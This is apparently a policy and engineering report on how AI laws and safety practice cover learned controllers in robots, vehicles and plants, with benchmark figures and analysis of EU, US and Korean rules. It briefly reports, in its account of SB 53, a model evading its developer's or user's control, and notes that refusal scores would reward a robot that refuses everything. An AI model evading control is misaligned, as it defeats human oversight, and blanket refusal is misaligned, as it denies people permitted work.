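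On the tabletop tasks, 15 models succeeded more than 90% of the time, but each broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of its runs. On the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of each model's successful runs broke a rule. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest kitchen success rate, 81.9%, but 50.1% of its runs were free of violations.

The simulated tests show that runs counted as successful can still involve rough handling. In a small trial on a real robot arm, Fan and colleagues also found violations in 4 of 26 successful runs. The percentages from simulation do not show how often a robot would hurt someone, because the scenes contained no people, a 5-millimetre nudge is usually harmless, and simulated contact forces can be inaccurate. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every model broke a rule, so the rule may not suit the task.

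Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included simulated human hands in their benchmark, *LIBERO-Safety*. They trained eight models on collision-free demonstrations and stopped a run as soon as the robot broke a safety rule. The best model overall, π0.5, completed between 51% and 59% of the tasks that required it to avoid a hand holding an object. At the hardest level of those tasks, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs and collided in 10.0%. Many failures in the benchmark were harmless, such as stopping for too long or reaching for the wrong object. A conventional motion planner with privileged information about the scene succeeded in 87.0% of runs at the same hardest level and never collided. Where a robot can measure the positions of objects reliably, it may be safer to let the model choose the goal and have a planner control the movement.

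Cui and colleagues also tested whether two other models refused unsafe instructions. RoboBrain2.0-7B refused 80% of the openly malicious instructions but only 20% of the most subtle ones. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56% of the openly malicious instructions and 36% of the most subtle. The score counts only refusals of unsafe instructions, so a robot that refused every instruction, including safe ones, would score 100%.

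*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) is broader, with 66 base scenarios in 13 categories of physical, instruction and vision hazards. None of these scores comes from a robot working in a factory, where people move unpredictably and hardware wears out.

### When the supplier changes the model

The driving results show why a higher version number is not enough evidence of safety. Alpamayo 2 improved almost as much as Alpamayo 1.5 when a crossing pedestrian was two seconds ahead, but less than half as much when the pedestrian was standing. The two versions recognised at similar rates that the person was standing in the lane, but the newer one braked less. An engineer who tested the update only on crossing pedestrians would have missed this difference.

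NVIDIA's robot model GR00T scored better after one update and worse after the next. In Fan and colleagues' kitchen tests, the share of runs without a violation rose from 40.7% for version N1.5 to 51.0% for N1.6, although the two versions started from different random conditions. On the tabletop tasks, the share fell from 78.4% for N1.6 to 72.0% for N1.7. Differences in how developers adapted each version to the tasks may explain some of these changes, but a customer would get the combined effect of the new version and its adaptation.

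Owners can keep a fixed copy of the model and run their own tests before replacing it, but this is harder when the model runs on the supplier's computers. CISA and ASD's ACSC, its Australian counterpart, recommend asking suppliers where a model runs, whether it can work on site without a constant internet connection, and when the operator can disable it. They also want suppliers to tell customers about any signs they find that a model can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

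### What the cyber agencies advise

These recommendations come from the guidance for infrastructure owners cited earlier, which CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025. It has four principles:

- Understand AI, including its particular risks and the training staff need.
- Consider whether AI suits the task, or whether an established technology would do.
- Establish governance, with clear responsibilities and testing outside the live plant first.
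- Build oversight and failsafe mechanisms into the AI and the systems that use it.

The guidance places AI uses on the Purdue model, a common way of dividing plant networks into layers.

| Level | What it contains | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Control systems for one process | Early warning of equipment trouble |
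| 3 | Systems for the whole site | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

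That clearly excludes a language model that triggers the tank's shutoff, but it is less clear whether it excludes one that only gives advice. If a model tells an operator that an alarm is false, the operator formally makes the decision, but the model may have determined it. Plant owners should therefore make sure that an automatic shutoff still works if the operator follows bad advice. For AI that changes control logic during operation, the agencies recommend points at which a person can intervene, triggered for example by a safety threshold or a reading from another sensor.

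### Where security and safety conflict

Much of the guidance is about security, which protects data and control systems from attackers. It recommends encryption, access controls, intrusion detection and logs of what the AI does. Safety engineering protects people from harm by the physical process, whether the cause is an attacker, a worn valve or a badly trained network. It therefore also has to cover failures that involve no attacker, such as a secure model overfilling a tank.

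The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI system but the AI system has no standing connection back to the plant. This removes a route for attackers and prevents the model from sending commands to a valve.

Other security measures can create hazards unless engineers plan for them.

| Situation | What security favours | What safety needs | A possible solution |
|---|---|---|---|
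| Suspected intrusion | Disconnecting the model at once | A process that stays under control | Switch to a conventional fallback first |
| Emergency override | Strict log-in | Action within seconds | A physical stop button that needs no log-in |
| Messages to a controller | Encryption and inspection | Commands that arrive on time | Count the delay in the safety margin |

Updates cause the most difficult conflict. The agencies advise owners to install patches and update models regularly, but safety evidence applies only to the version that engineers tested. If fixing a security flaw in the tank's learned shutoff requires a new model, repeating the 1,500 failure-free demands would take another five months. The owner should not leave the flaw open for that long or trust the new model without the tests. A plant that has kept a conventional shutoff can disconnect the learned one immediately and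 keep running while engineers test the replacement. Without a conventional shutoff, the safe choice may be to stop filling the tank.

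## Which AI systems the law reaches

Every AI law has a trigger, which is the fact that brings a system within the law's scope. A scale trigger depends on how much computation a developer used to train a model, a capability trigger depends on what the model can do, and a use trigger depends on the job someone gives it. Only a use trigger could cover the solvent tank's network, because the network is far too small for any scale trigger now in force and can only move a valve. A large language model that advised the tank's operator might meet all three kinds of trigger.

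### Large and capable models

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 317 years to do that many.

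The compute threshold is a proxy for capability. *AI Act Documents*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities shown by the most advanced general-purpose models. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. SpringLex's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) reproduces the Act's criteria for designation, which include the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the training compute. The Commission also considers benchmark results, the number of users and the tools the model can use, which is the closest criterion to what the model is connected to.

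The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely. An overflow caused by the tank's own network is clearly outside this definition. If a very large language model gave one operator bad advice, the rules would cover the model, but the resulting accident would probably not be a systemic risk. The same advice given at hundreds of waterworks might be a systemic risk.

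California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations and does not cover models below it on the basis of their capabilities. *SB 1011* (2026), an analysis of a later bill by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, summarises SB 53 as requiring large developers to adopt protocols for catastrophic risks, disclose information about their models and send reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most of these duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

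SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the amount of harm and by how the model contributes to it. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
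- evaded the control of its developer or user.

If a model above the threshold ran a chemical plant, misread a sensor and released a gas that killed 60 people, the accident would probably fall outside the definition. The harm would be large enough, but the model would not have built a weapon, intended a crime or escaped anyone's control. SB 53 separately requires developers to report a "loss of control" that injures or kills even one person. A regulator might apply that phrase to a wrong valve command, though it more naturally describes a model acting against its instructions.

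New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to bring it closer to SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same compute threshold and revenue limit as SB 53 and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, so it probably wouldn't cover the gas release either. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

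All three laws apply only to models built for a broad range of tasks. They would not cover a network trained only to drive, however much computation its developer used.

### Safety components in EU law

The AI Act also regulates AI systems based on their use, regardless of model size. It classes a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that falls under listed EU product laws and needs outside assessment. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness.

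None of these requirements applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). The EU published it on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and it took effect on 27 July.

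Many existing systems will stay outside the requirements even after those dates. A supplier that sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without complying until it significantly changes the design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus does not settle whether retraining a network counts as a significant change, although retraining can invalidate most of the evidence that the network is safe.

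The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. A system qualifies if it performs a safety function, which now means that its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, performance optimisation and similar purposes no longer qualifies. Parliament and the Council limited this exclusion by adding that AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies.

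The waterworks model chooses tank levels to reduce pumping costs, so it performs no safety function. It would still seem to be a safety component if a bad target could flood a control room where people work. If a fixed limit in the controller blocks every dangerous target, the model probably would not be a safety component.

### The Commission's draft examples

In May 2026 the European Commission began a five-week consultation on draft guidelines for which AI systems are high-risk. For products, the test based on failure covers many ordinary control systems. The Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* lists a lift's door timer, a car's lane assistant and a crop sprayer that might not account for people nearby. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* adds a program that makes a household gas appliance more efficient, because a failure could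 produce carbon monoxide.

For infrastructure, the draft is narrower and less consistent. These examples come from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | AI that adjusts traffic lights | AI that analyses traffic flow without changing signals |
| Water and gas | AI pressure sensor for drinking water | Maintenance forecasts for a gas pipeline |
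| Public transport and electricity | Live translation between drivers and a control centre | Forecasts of grid imbalances |
| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load or shutdown | Anomaly detection whose results an operator checks |

The Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it excludes the forecasting system because the link to harm is indirect. Yet a long power cut can endanger patients at home and stop water pumps, even if the Commission could argue that a disrupted supply does not by itself endanger anyone.

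The two examples of anomaly detection are even harder to tell apart, since in both a person uses the output to make a decision. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the same draft states that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so an operator's check should not exclude the anomaly detector from that category. A supplier could reasonably conclude from the draft that the detector is high-risk or that it is not.

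McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the infrastructure category a "narrow gateway". The category leaves out chemical plants, so the tank's learned controller could count as high-risk only through the product rules, for instance as part of regulated equipment for explosive atmospheres.

### Who checks, and who must cooperate

High-risk AI systems do not always need an independent check. Suppliers of infrastructure AI assess their own systems. For products, whether an outside body is involved depends on the ordinary product law, even if the product contains high-risk AI. If that law lets a manufacturer assess its own product under harmonised standards (official European technical standards), the manufacturer must also apply such standards, or equivalent official specifications, for the AI requirements.

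If a plant owner connects a general-purpose AI system to the plant in a way that makes it a high-risk safety component, the owner takes over the supplier's duties under the AI Act. The original supplier must then hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. A separate provision requires a written agreement with companies whose models form part of a high-risk system, which may give the owner another way to get the information.

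The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, will also supervise many systems that developers build on their own models. The Omnibus leaves systems in regulated products and critical infrastructure to other authorities. The officials who know most about a large model may therefore not check how someone has connected it to a machine.

### Machinery and self-evolving components

The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to cars, trains or aircraft. EU lawmakers have to add matching requirements to each sector's laws, alongside instruments such as the UN driving regulations and EASA's proposals. The Omnibus moved machinery into this group of indirectly covered products. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) explain that this change is meant to keep the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation from both applying to the same machine.

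The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation and make them apply by 2 August 2028, the same date as for other products. How demanding those requirements are will depend on what the Commission writes.

The Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires outside assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and for machines that contain such systems. Manufacturers cannot avoid the assessment by following harmonised standards.

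The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could mean any component whose behaviour came from training, or only one that keeps learning after sale. The narrower reading would exclude the components engineers are most likely to use, because ISO/IEC's technical report on AI and functional safety requires a network in a safety function to stay fixed between releases. A vision model that guards a factory robot might then fall only under the Regulation's rules for devices that detect people, which manufacturers can assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards.

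The broad reading fits the law's purpose better, because training makes a neural network hard to check even if the network stops learning afterwards. But this reading would require outside assessment of very simple learned formulas that engineers can review by hand.

### South Korea's two triggers

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. One provision covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also meet conditions on how advanced they are and how seriously they could affect people. Developers of these models must identify and reduce risks throughout each model's life and monitor safety incidents.

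The law has a separate category based on use, called "high-impact" AI. It covers systems that could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields, which include energy supply, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport. Companies responsible for these systems need a risk-management plan, human supervision and records of their safety measures. They can ask the science ministry to confirm whether a system qualifies.

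The use trigger is well suited to ordinary control failures, because a small network that could contaminate drinking water may be high-impact even though it would never approach the compute threshold. But the list does not name chemical plants or factory machinery, so the solvent tank is probably outside it. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

### Montana's policy after deployment

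Montana has one of the few laws specifically for AI that controls infrastructure. It is part of the Right to Compute Act of 2025, whose main purpose is to limit government restrictions on computing. The full duty is two sentences long. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), when a "critical" AI system controls a critical facility, even partly, the deployer must develop a reasonable risk-management policy "after deploying the system".

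The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards institute NIST. The law also cites ISO/IEC 4200, presumably a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management. A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. The section sets no deadline, and it does not require the owner to test the system or anyone to review the policy.

The most obvious weakness is the timing. A waterworks could connect a learned controller to its pumps today and comply with the law by writing the policy later. By then, changes such as adding a separate level gauge would cost more, and the public would already have been exposed to the hazard. An earlier version of the bill would have required deployers to be able to disable the AI and return the facility to human control, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

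The definitions narrow the law further. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025), an AI system is critical only if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but the list does not define that term. Other US laws use it for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. If a Montana court followed them, a controller that only moved valves would not be critical, and the infrastructure provision would cover almost nothing. A court might therefore prefer a broader reading.

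Several exemptions could also matter in a plant:

- AI that performs a narrow procedural task
- AI that does preparatory work for an assessment behind a consequential decision
- AI that detects decision-making patterns or departures from them
- technology that answers questions or makes recommendations in natural language, if its terms of use prohibit unlawful content.

The last of these would exempt most commercial chatbots. A language model that tells an operator to ignore a real alarm could be outside the law simply because it has ordinary terms of use.

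### Two California bills that stalled

California considered stricter rules in two bills by Senator Jerry McNerney. SB 833 would have applied to state agencies that use AI to operate or oversee critical infrastructure. A person would have had to monitor the AI in real time and approve each action in advance. If the agency's oversight staff decided this was too disruptive, they could have reviewed the AI's actions periodically instead.

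The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) records the arguments about the bill. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, wrote that vital systems need checks because they cannot rely on trial and error. The industry group TechNet mainly opposed a section on incident reports, arguing that the reports could expose confidential information and that the state might publish them before anyone had established the facts. McNerney agreed to remove that section, which was the part of the bill most likely to produce evidence about how often such systems fail.

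The exception for disruptive approvals was necessary because nobody can approve a valve command every second. But an agency that used it would not have had to replace human approval with an automatic safeguard. Periodic review can find a bad command only after it has been carried out, when a tank may already have overflowed.

The Senate passed SB 833 by 37 votes to none. An Assembly committee then held it on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025).

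SB 1011 targeted electricity and gas utilities. As introduced, it would have required a person to approve every output of a "high-risk automated decision system" and a licensed engineer to approve engineering decisions. Utilities would also have had to file a safety plan and run each system for 18 months in a staging mode, with a person approving every change, before using it in operations. Labour unions sponsored the bill, which also restricted layoffs. McNerney argued that AI can make things up and that unchecked errors could cause equipment failures and power cuts.

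Utilities objected that the bill covered much more than AI. The Senate energy committee agreed that the bill's definition would include automatic reclosers, which cut power when they detect a fault and restore it if the fault clears, and valves that shut off gas during an earthquake. These devices are useful because they act before a person can respond, so requiring human approval could have increased the danger. The California Municipal Utilities Association called the bill a "de-facto ban" on such systems at publicly owned utilities.

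A fixed staging period is also a poor measure of evidence. Eighteen months would provide plenty of evidence about a system that makes thousands of recommendations a day, but a protective function needed once every two years would probably face no more than one real demand in that time.

The committee suggested limiting the bill to AI models and having the state utilities commission set standards. The Senate amended SB 1011 twice, and it passed its last committee by 5 votes to 2. On 28 May 2026 the Senate moved it to the inactive file at McNerney's own request, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026). The two-year legislative session has since ended, so either proposal would need a new bill.

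### The laws in December 2026

The table leaves out the California bills because neither became law.

| Law | Trigger | Who has the duty | Main duty | Outside assessment | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or capability | Model developer | Test the model and reduce systemic risks | Not routine | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Model developer, mostly large ones | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | None | January 2026 |
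| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations | Large model developer | Similar to SB 53, with faster reporting | None | January 2027 |
| South Korea, scale | At least 10²⁶ operations and other conditions | Model developer | Manage risks throughout the model's life | None | January 2026 |
| South Korea, use | High impact in a listed field | Company offering the AI or a service that uses it | Risk plan, human supervision, records | None; ministry can confirm status | January 2026 |
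| EU AI Act, infrastructure | Safety component in listed infrastructure | Mainly the supplier | High-risk requirements | None | December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, products | Safety component in listed products | Mainly the supplier | High-risk requirements | Depends on product law | August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Self-evolving safety component | Manufacturer | Machinery safety requirements | Required | January 2027; AI additions by August 2028 |
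| Montana | Critical AI controlling a critical facility | Deployer | Write a risk policy | None | 2025 |

### Engineering or paperwork?

A law can cover the right systems and still impose the wrong requirements. Researchers at George Mason University reviewed 292 US cyber policy documents issued between 2000 and 2025 for their requirements on systems that control physical processes. They classified each obligation by whether it helps an operator anticipate trouble, withstand it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. Help Net Security's *The checklist problem behind critical infrastructure cyber safety* reports that the obligations were concentrated on anticipation, mostly in the form of plans, staffing rules and documentation.

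Of the obligations to withstand an attack or failure, 87% referred operators to an outside technical standard, and 61% of those references were to general IT security catalogues. If each obligation contains one reference, about half of these obligations refer to a catalogue that covers passwords and logs, for example, but not hazard analysis. Only eight recovery obligations were for physical systems, and seven of those were duties to notify the government. An operator could meet those seven with no way to bring its plant to a safe state when the computers fail.

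The requirements also depended heavily on the regulator. The federal energy regulator sets firm engineering requirements for dam operators. An order required railways to divide their networks into separate segments, but a 2024 proposal would replace that order with a programme based on plans for correcting problems.

In a 2025 survey Help Net Security cites, 69% of defence contractors claimed to meet a security standard, but only 30% had passed a verified assessment. That standard protects information, so the gap does not measure physical safety, but it suggests that regulators should be careful about relying on an operator's own declaration of compliance.

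The study counts requirements in documents, so it does not show what operators do, and defence and national-security documents are overrepresented. It covers cyber policy but not the US workplace-safety rules that require a hazard analysis for many dangerous chemical processes. Its results therefore apply best to infrastructure where cyber policy is the main source of rules for digital controls.

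The George Mason researchers propose that operators link each safeguard to a specific physical hazard, present the evidence in an assurance case (a term that includes safety cases) and install fallbacks that work without software, such as mechanical interlocks. Because resilient designs cost more, the researchers also want federal subsidies for dividing networks into segments, recovery systems independent of the main network and isolation enforced by hardware.

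Judged by these proposals, Montana's law is almost entirely paperwork, because an owner can comply without changing anything in the plant. The EU's high-risk rules include engineering requirements for accuracy and robustness, but the AI Act mentions fail-safe plans only as one possible way to achieve robustness. The duty that Montana dropped would have been more useful than the policy it kept, because the owner of a waterworks would have needed another way to run the pumps in order to disable a learned controller safely.

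## Whether size and capability thresholds capture integration risk

Integration risk depends on what a component is connected to and how, not only on the component itself. Laws that single out large models set the threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ training operations. Models that control machines often need far less computation to train.

### How much compute a machine's model needs

For many neural networks, training compute is roughly:

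training compute = 6 × parameters × training examples

For a language model, each token (a word or part of a word) counts as one example. Processing an example takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* repeats a European Commission example that fits the formula. Training a language model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10²² operations.

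The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have about 13,000 weights each. Training one on a billion examples, counting repeats, would take about 8 × 10¹³ operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the top speed of an NVIDIA A100, a widely used AI chip, as 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip would finish the training in a quarter of a second.

A robot model takes far more computation to train. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes one with 7 billion parameters, built on a language model. If that language model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, its training took about 8 × 10²² operations, which would take one A100 more than eight years. The robot training that followed took 21,500 chip-hours, which adds at most 2.4 × 10²² operations.

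| Model | Training compute | Times below 10²⁵ | Times below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One collision-avoidance network | 8 × 10¹³ | 130 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| All 45 networks | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8 billion | 28 billion |
| Robot model, language training only | 8 × 10²² | 120 | 1,200 |
| Robot model with robot training, at most | 1.1 × 10²³ | 93 | 930 |

The assumptions would have to be badly wrong to change the result. Even with ten times as many tokens as assumed, the robot model's language training would be at one-twelfth of the EU's threshold. Other published robot models are similar in size. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) puts most of the vision-language models inside them at 2 to 4 billion parameters, and *VLM4VLA* (2026) gives a general range of 1 to 10 billion for open models. A model with 10 billion parameters would have to train on about 170 trillion tokens to reach the 10²⁵ threshold.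 However, companies may build unpublished robot models on much larger vision-language models, and those could exceed the threshold.

The compute total also depends on what a regulator counts. The EU AI Act's preamble includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1%. They note an exception in Swift, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its first training. Even at that ratio, the robot model in the table would use only one-fortieth of the 10²⁵ threshold.

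The robot model might not even count as general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a model needs more than 10²³ operations and the ability to generate language, images or video. The robot model is close to that figure, but its output is movement.

### Four systems and three triggers

Suppose a drone's autopilot flies whatever turn its collision-avoidance networks choose. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reports that these networks take up about 3 megabytes and approximate a set of lookup tables of over 2 gigabytes, which was too large for older aircraft computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that a wrong instruction from such a system could turn an aircraft towards another aircraft instead of away from it.

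The second system is a driverless car whose network can only drive. The third is a large language model that drafts letters for a water company. It has 500 billion parameters, and training it on 40 trillion tokens took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. It has no access to other software, and an employee reads every letter. The fourth is the same model after the company connects it to the pumps and valves of a waterworks.

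The table shows how the scale, capability and use triggers would treat each system, judged only by integration risk.

| System | Can a wrong output injure someone directly? | Scale trigger | Capability trigger | Use trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone's small networks | Yes | Miss | Miss | Hit, if the law covers aviation |
| Driverless car | Yes | Miss | Miss | Hit, mainly through vehicle law |
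| Large model drafting letters | Hardly | Needless hit | Needless hit | Correctly left out |
| Large model running pumps | Yes | Hit, but for other risks | Hit, but for other risks | Hit |

The EU's scale threshold does not apply to the car because, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission's guidelines exclude specialised models that cannot perform a broad range of tasks.

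The systems in the last two rows differ only in whether they are connected to the pumps. The scale and capability triggers give the same result for both systems, so neither trigger depends on that connection. If the company replaced the large model with one of 7 billion parameters, the scale trigger would no longer apply, even though the pumps would be just as dangerous and the smaller model might make more mistakes.

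The laws don't need to cover the letter-drafting model to control integration risk, but someone else could use the same model to plan a cyberattack, which is one reason the laws exist. They also place their duties on the developer, so the water company's letter-writers have nothing extra to do. But the thresholds will probably cover more such models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶.

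Use triggers also misclassify some systems. South Korea's, for example, would probably miss a small network that controlled the solvent tank's shutoff. These four systems were chosen to show where the triggers differ, so they cannot show how often each trigger fails in practice.

### The argument against thresholds, premise by premise

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safeguards for very large AI models. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill did not account for whether an AI system was used in a high-risk environment. He objected that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, while smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He warned that the bill's focus on large models could give the public a false sense of security.

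Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. A scale or capability threshold measures the model alone.
2. The harm a wrong output can do depends heavily on what surrounds the model.
3. The model's size or capability does not reveal those surroundings.
4. No other rule covers the dangerous systems that the threshold leaves out.

The first three are enough to show that a threshold cannot identify integration risk, but the stronger claim that the law leaves people unprotected requires the fourth.

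*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) supports the first premise. A compute count describes one model, but products often pass data through several models in sequence, and the rules did not make clear whether to add their compute together. Adding it would make little difference here, because the combined compute of all 45 collision-avoidance networks is still billions of times below the thresholds. The EU's designation process is a partial exception to the premise, since it can take into account the tools a model can use, though not the valves in a particular plant.

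For the second premise, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose the idea of "embodiment gain", the added capability a model gets from sensors and actuators. An invented fact that would misinform a chatbot's user could make a robot hit someone. They conclude that managing such risks requires cooperation across the whole supply chain as well as model testing.

They would give extra duties to companies whose systems add significantly to the capabilities of the model they are built on. This fits a general-purpose robot better than a waterworks, where connecting a language model to one valve creates the hazard but adds almost nothing that a capability test would measure. Most of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in how regulators divide responsibility between model developers and their customers, although the paper does say that rules for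 models should stay.

Newsom asserts the third premise in his message without giving an example, but the collision-avoidance networks are one. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reported that the networks performed as well as the original table in simulation. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion and found them unsafe. The result concerns an early prototype, so it is little evidence about any system in service, but it does show that a tiny network with authority over an aircraft's course can be dangerous.

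Heim and Koessler object that a model's size does indicate something about its use, because people are likely to use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily. That is probably true of general-purpose models, but it doesn't apply to the drone or the driverless car, because no threshold for general-purpose models covers their networks.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, mainly dispute the fourth premise. They defend training compute as an "initial filter" for general-purpose models and never proposed it for narrow systems. They think rules on the use of AI should depend on the type of application, and that most AI requirements should not depend on training compute.

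Compute has advantages for this limited job. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. Cutting compute usually makes the model weaker, so developers have little reason to do it just to stay under a threshold. Heim and Koessler admit that compute is a very crude measure of risk. It tracks how well a model predicts its data, which tracks the model's capabilities, which track risk, but each link is loose. They therefore want crude measures to trigger only light duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model, and better measures to trigger more demanding ones. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, roughly follows this principle by keeping a compute threshold but mostly requiring disclosure.

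The reply answers the charge that compute thresholds are badly designed, but it does not show that people near a chemical tank are protected. Later scrutiny can clear a model that the threshold caught needlessly, as when a developer shows the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. Nobody examines the systems that the threshold excludes, so those excluded wrongly are not caught later. These systems need a separate filter. The EU's does not apply yet, and the United States has little beyond sector-specific rules.

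A separate compute threshold for control systems would not solve this. Heim and Koessler would first ask whether compute tracks risk in that field and how many developers the threshold would cover. The threshold would have to be below 8 × 10¹³ operations to include one of the collision-avoidance networks, and it would then cover almost every neural network anyone trains, including those that sort holiday photos. Hooker describes a milder version of this problem in biology. A US executive order, since revoked, set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models, and one model exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing a new risk.

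Hooker prefers a threshold that moves each year to select the top 5% to 10% of models, ranked by several measures and possibly compared only with similar models. This would deal better with rapid progress in small models. It would capture integration risk only if one of the measures described how the model is connected to the rest of the system. Otherwise it might select the most advanced driving model and miss a less advanced one with no working emergency brake behind it.

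### Why plants can use risk limits directly

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose a different use for each of three kinds of threshold. Compute thresholds identify models that deserve a closer look. Capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, mark the point at which a developer has to add safeguards. Risk thresholds limit the likelihood and severity of harm. They consider risk thresholds the best basis for decisions in principle, but too unreliable to be decisive for the most advanced general-purpose models, because nobody can yet estimate those models' risks well.

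Risk limits are the established method for physical systems. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a public risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 10⁻⁶ as broadly acceptable. Between such limits, operators typically must keep reducing risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. The solvent tank's budget of one death in 100,000 years, or 10⁻⁵ a year, would fall between the nuclear limits if they applied to it.

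Engineers can use such a limit even when they cannot predict the model's errors. Suppose a large language model controls the tank's valve, and the engineers assume that it will bring the tank to the point of overflowing once a year. The budget allows 0.001 overflows a year, so the independent shutoff may fail on at most one demand in 1,000. This calculation uses neither the model's training compute nor its score on a biology test.

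Koessler and colleagues warn that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. That warning does apply to plants. For the tank, the number to watch would be the assumed demand rate, which the owner can compare with the plant's records every year.

### Does size matter at all?

Even if thresholds miss integration risk, a model's size is still relevant because it affects how many things the model can do, how well engineers can check it and how many sites depend on it.

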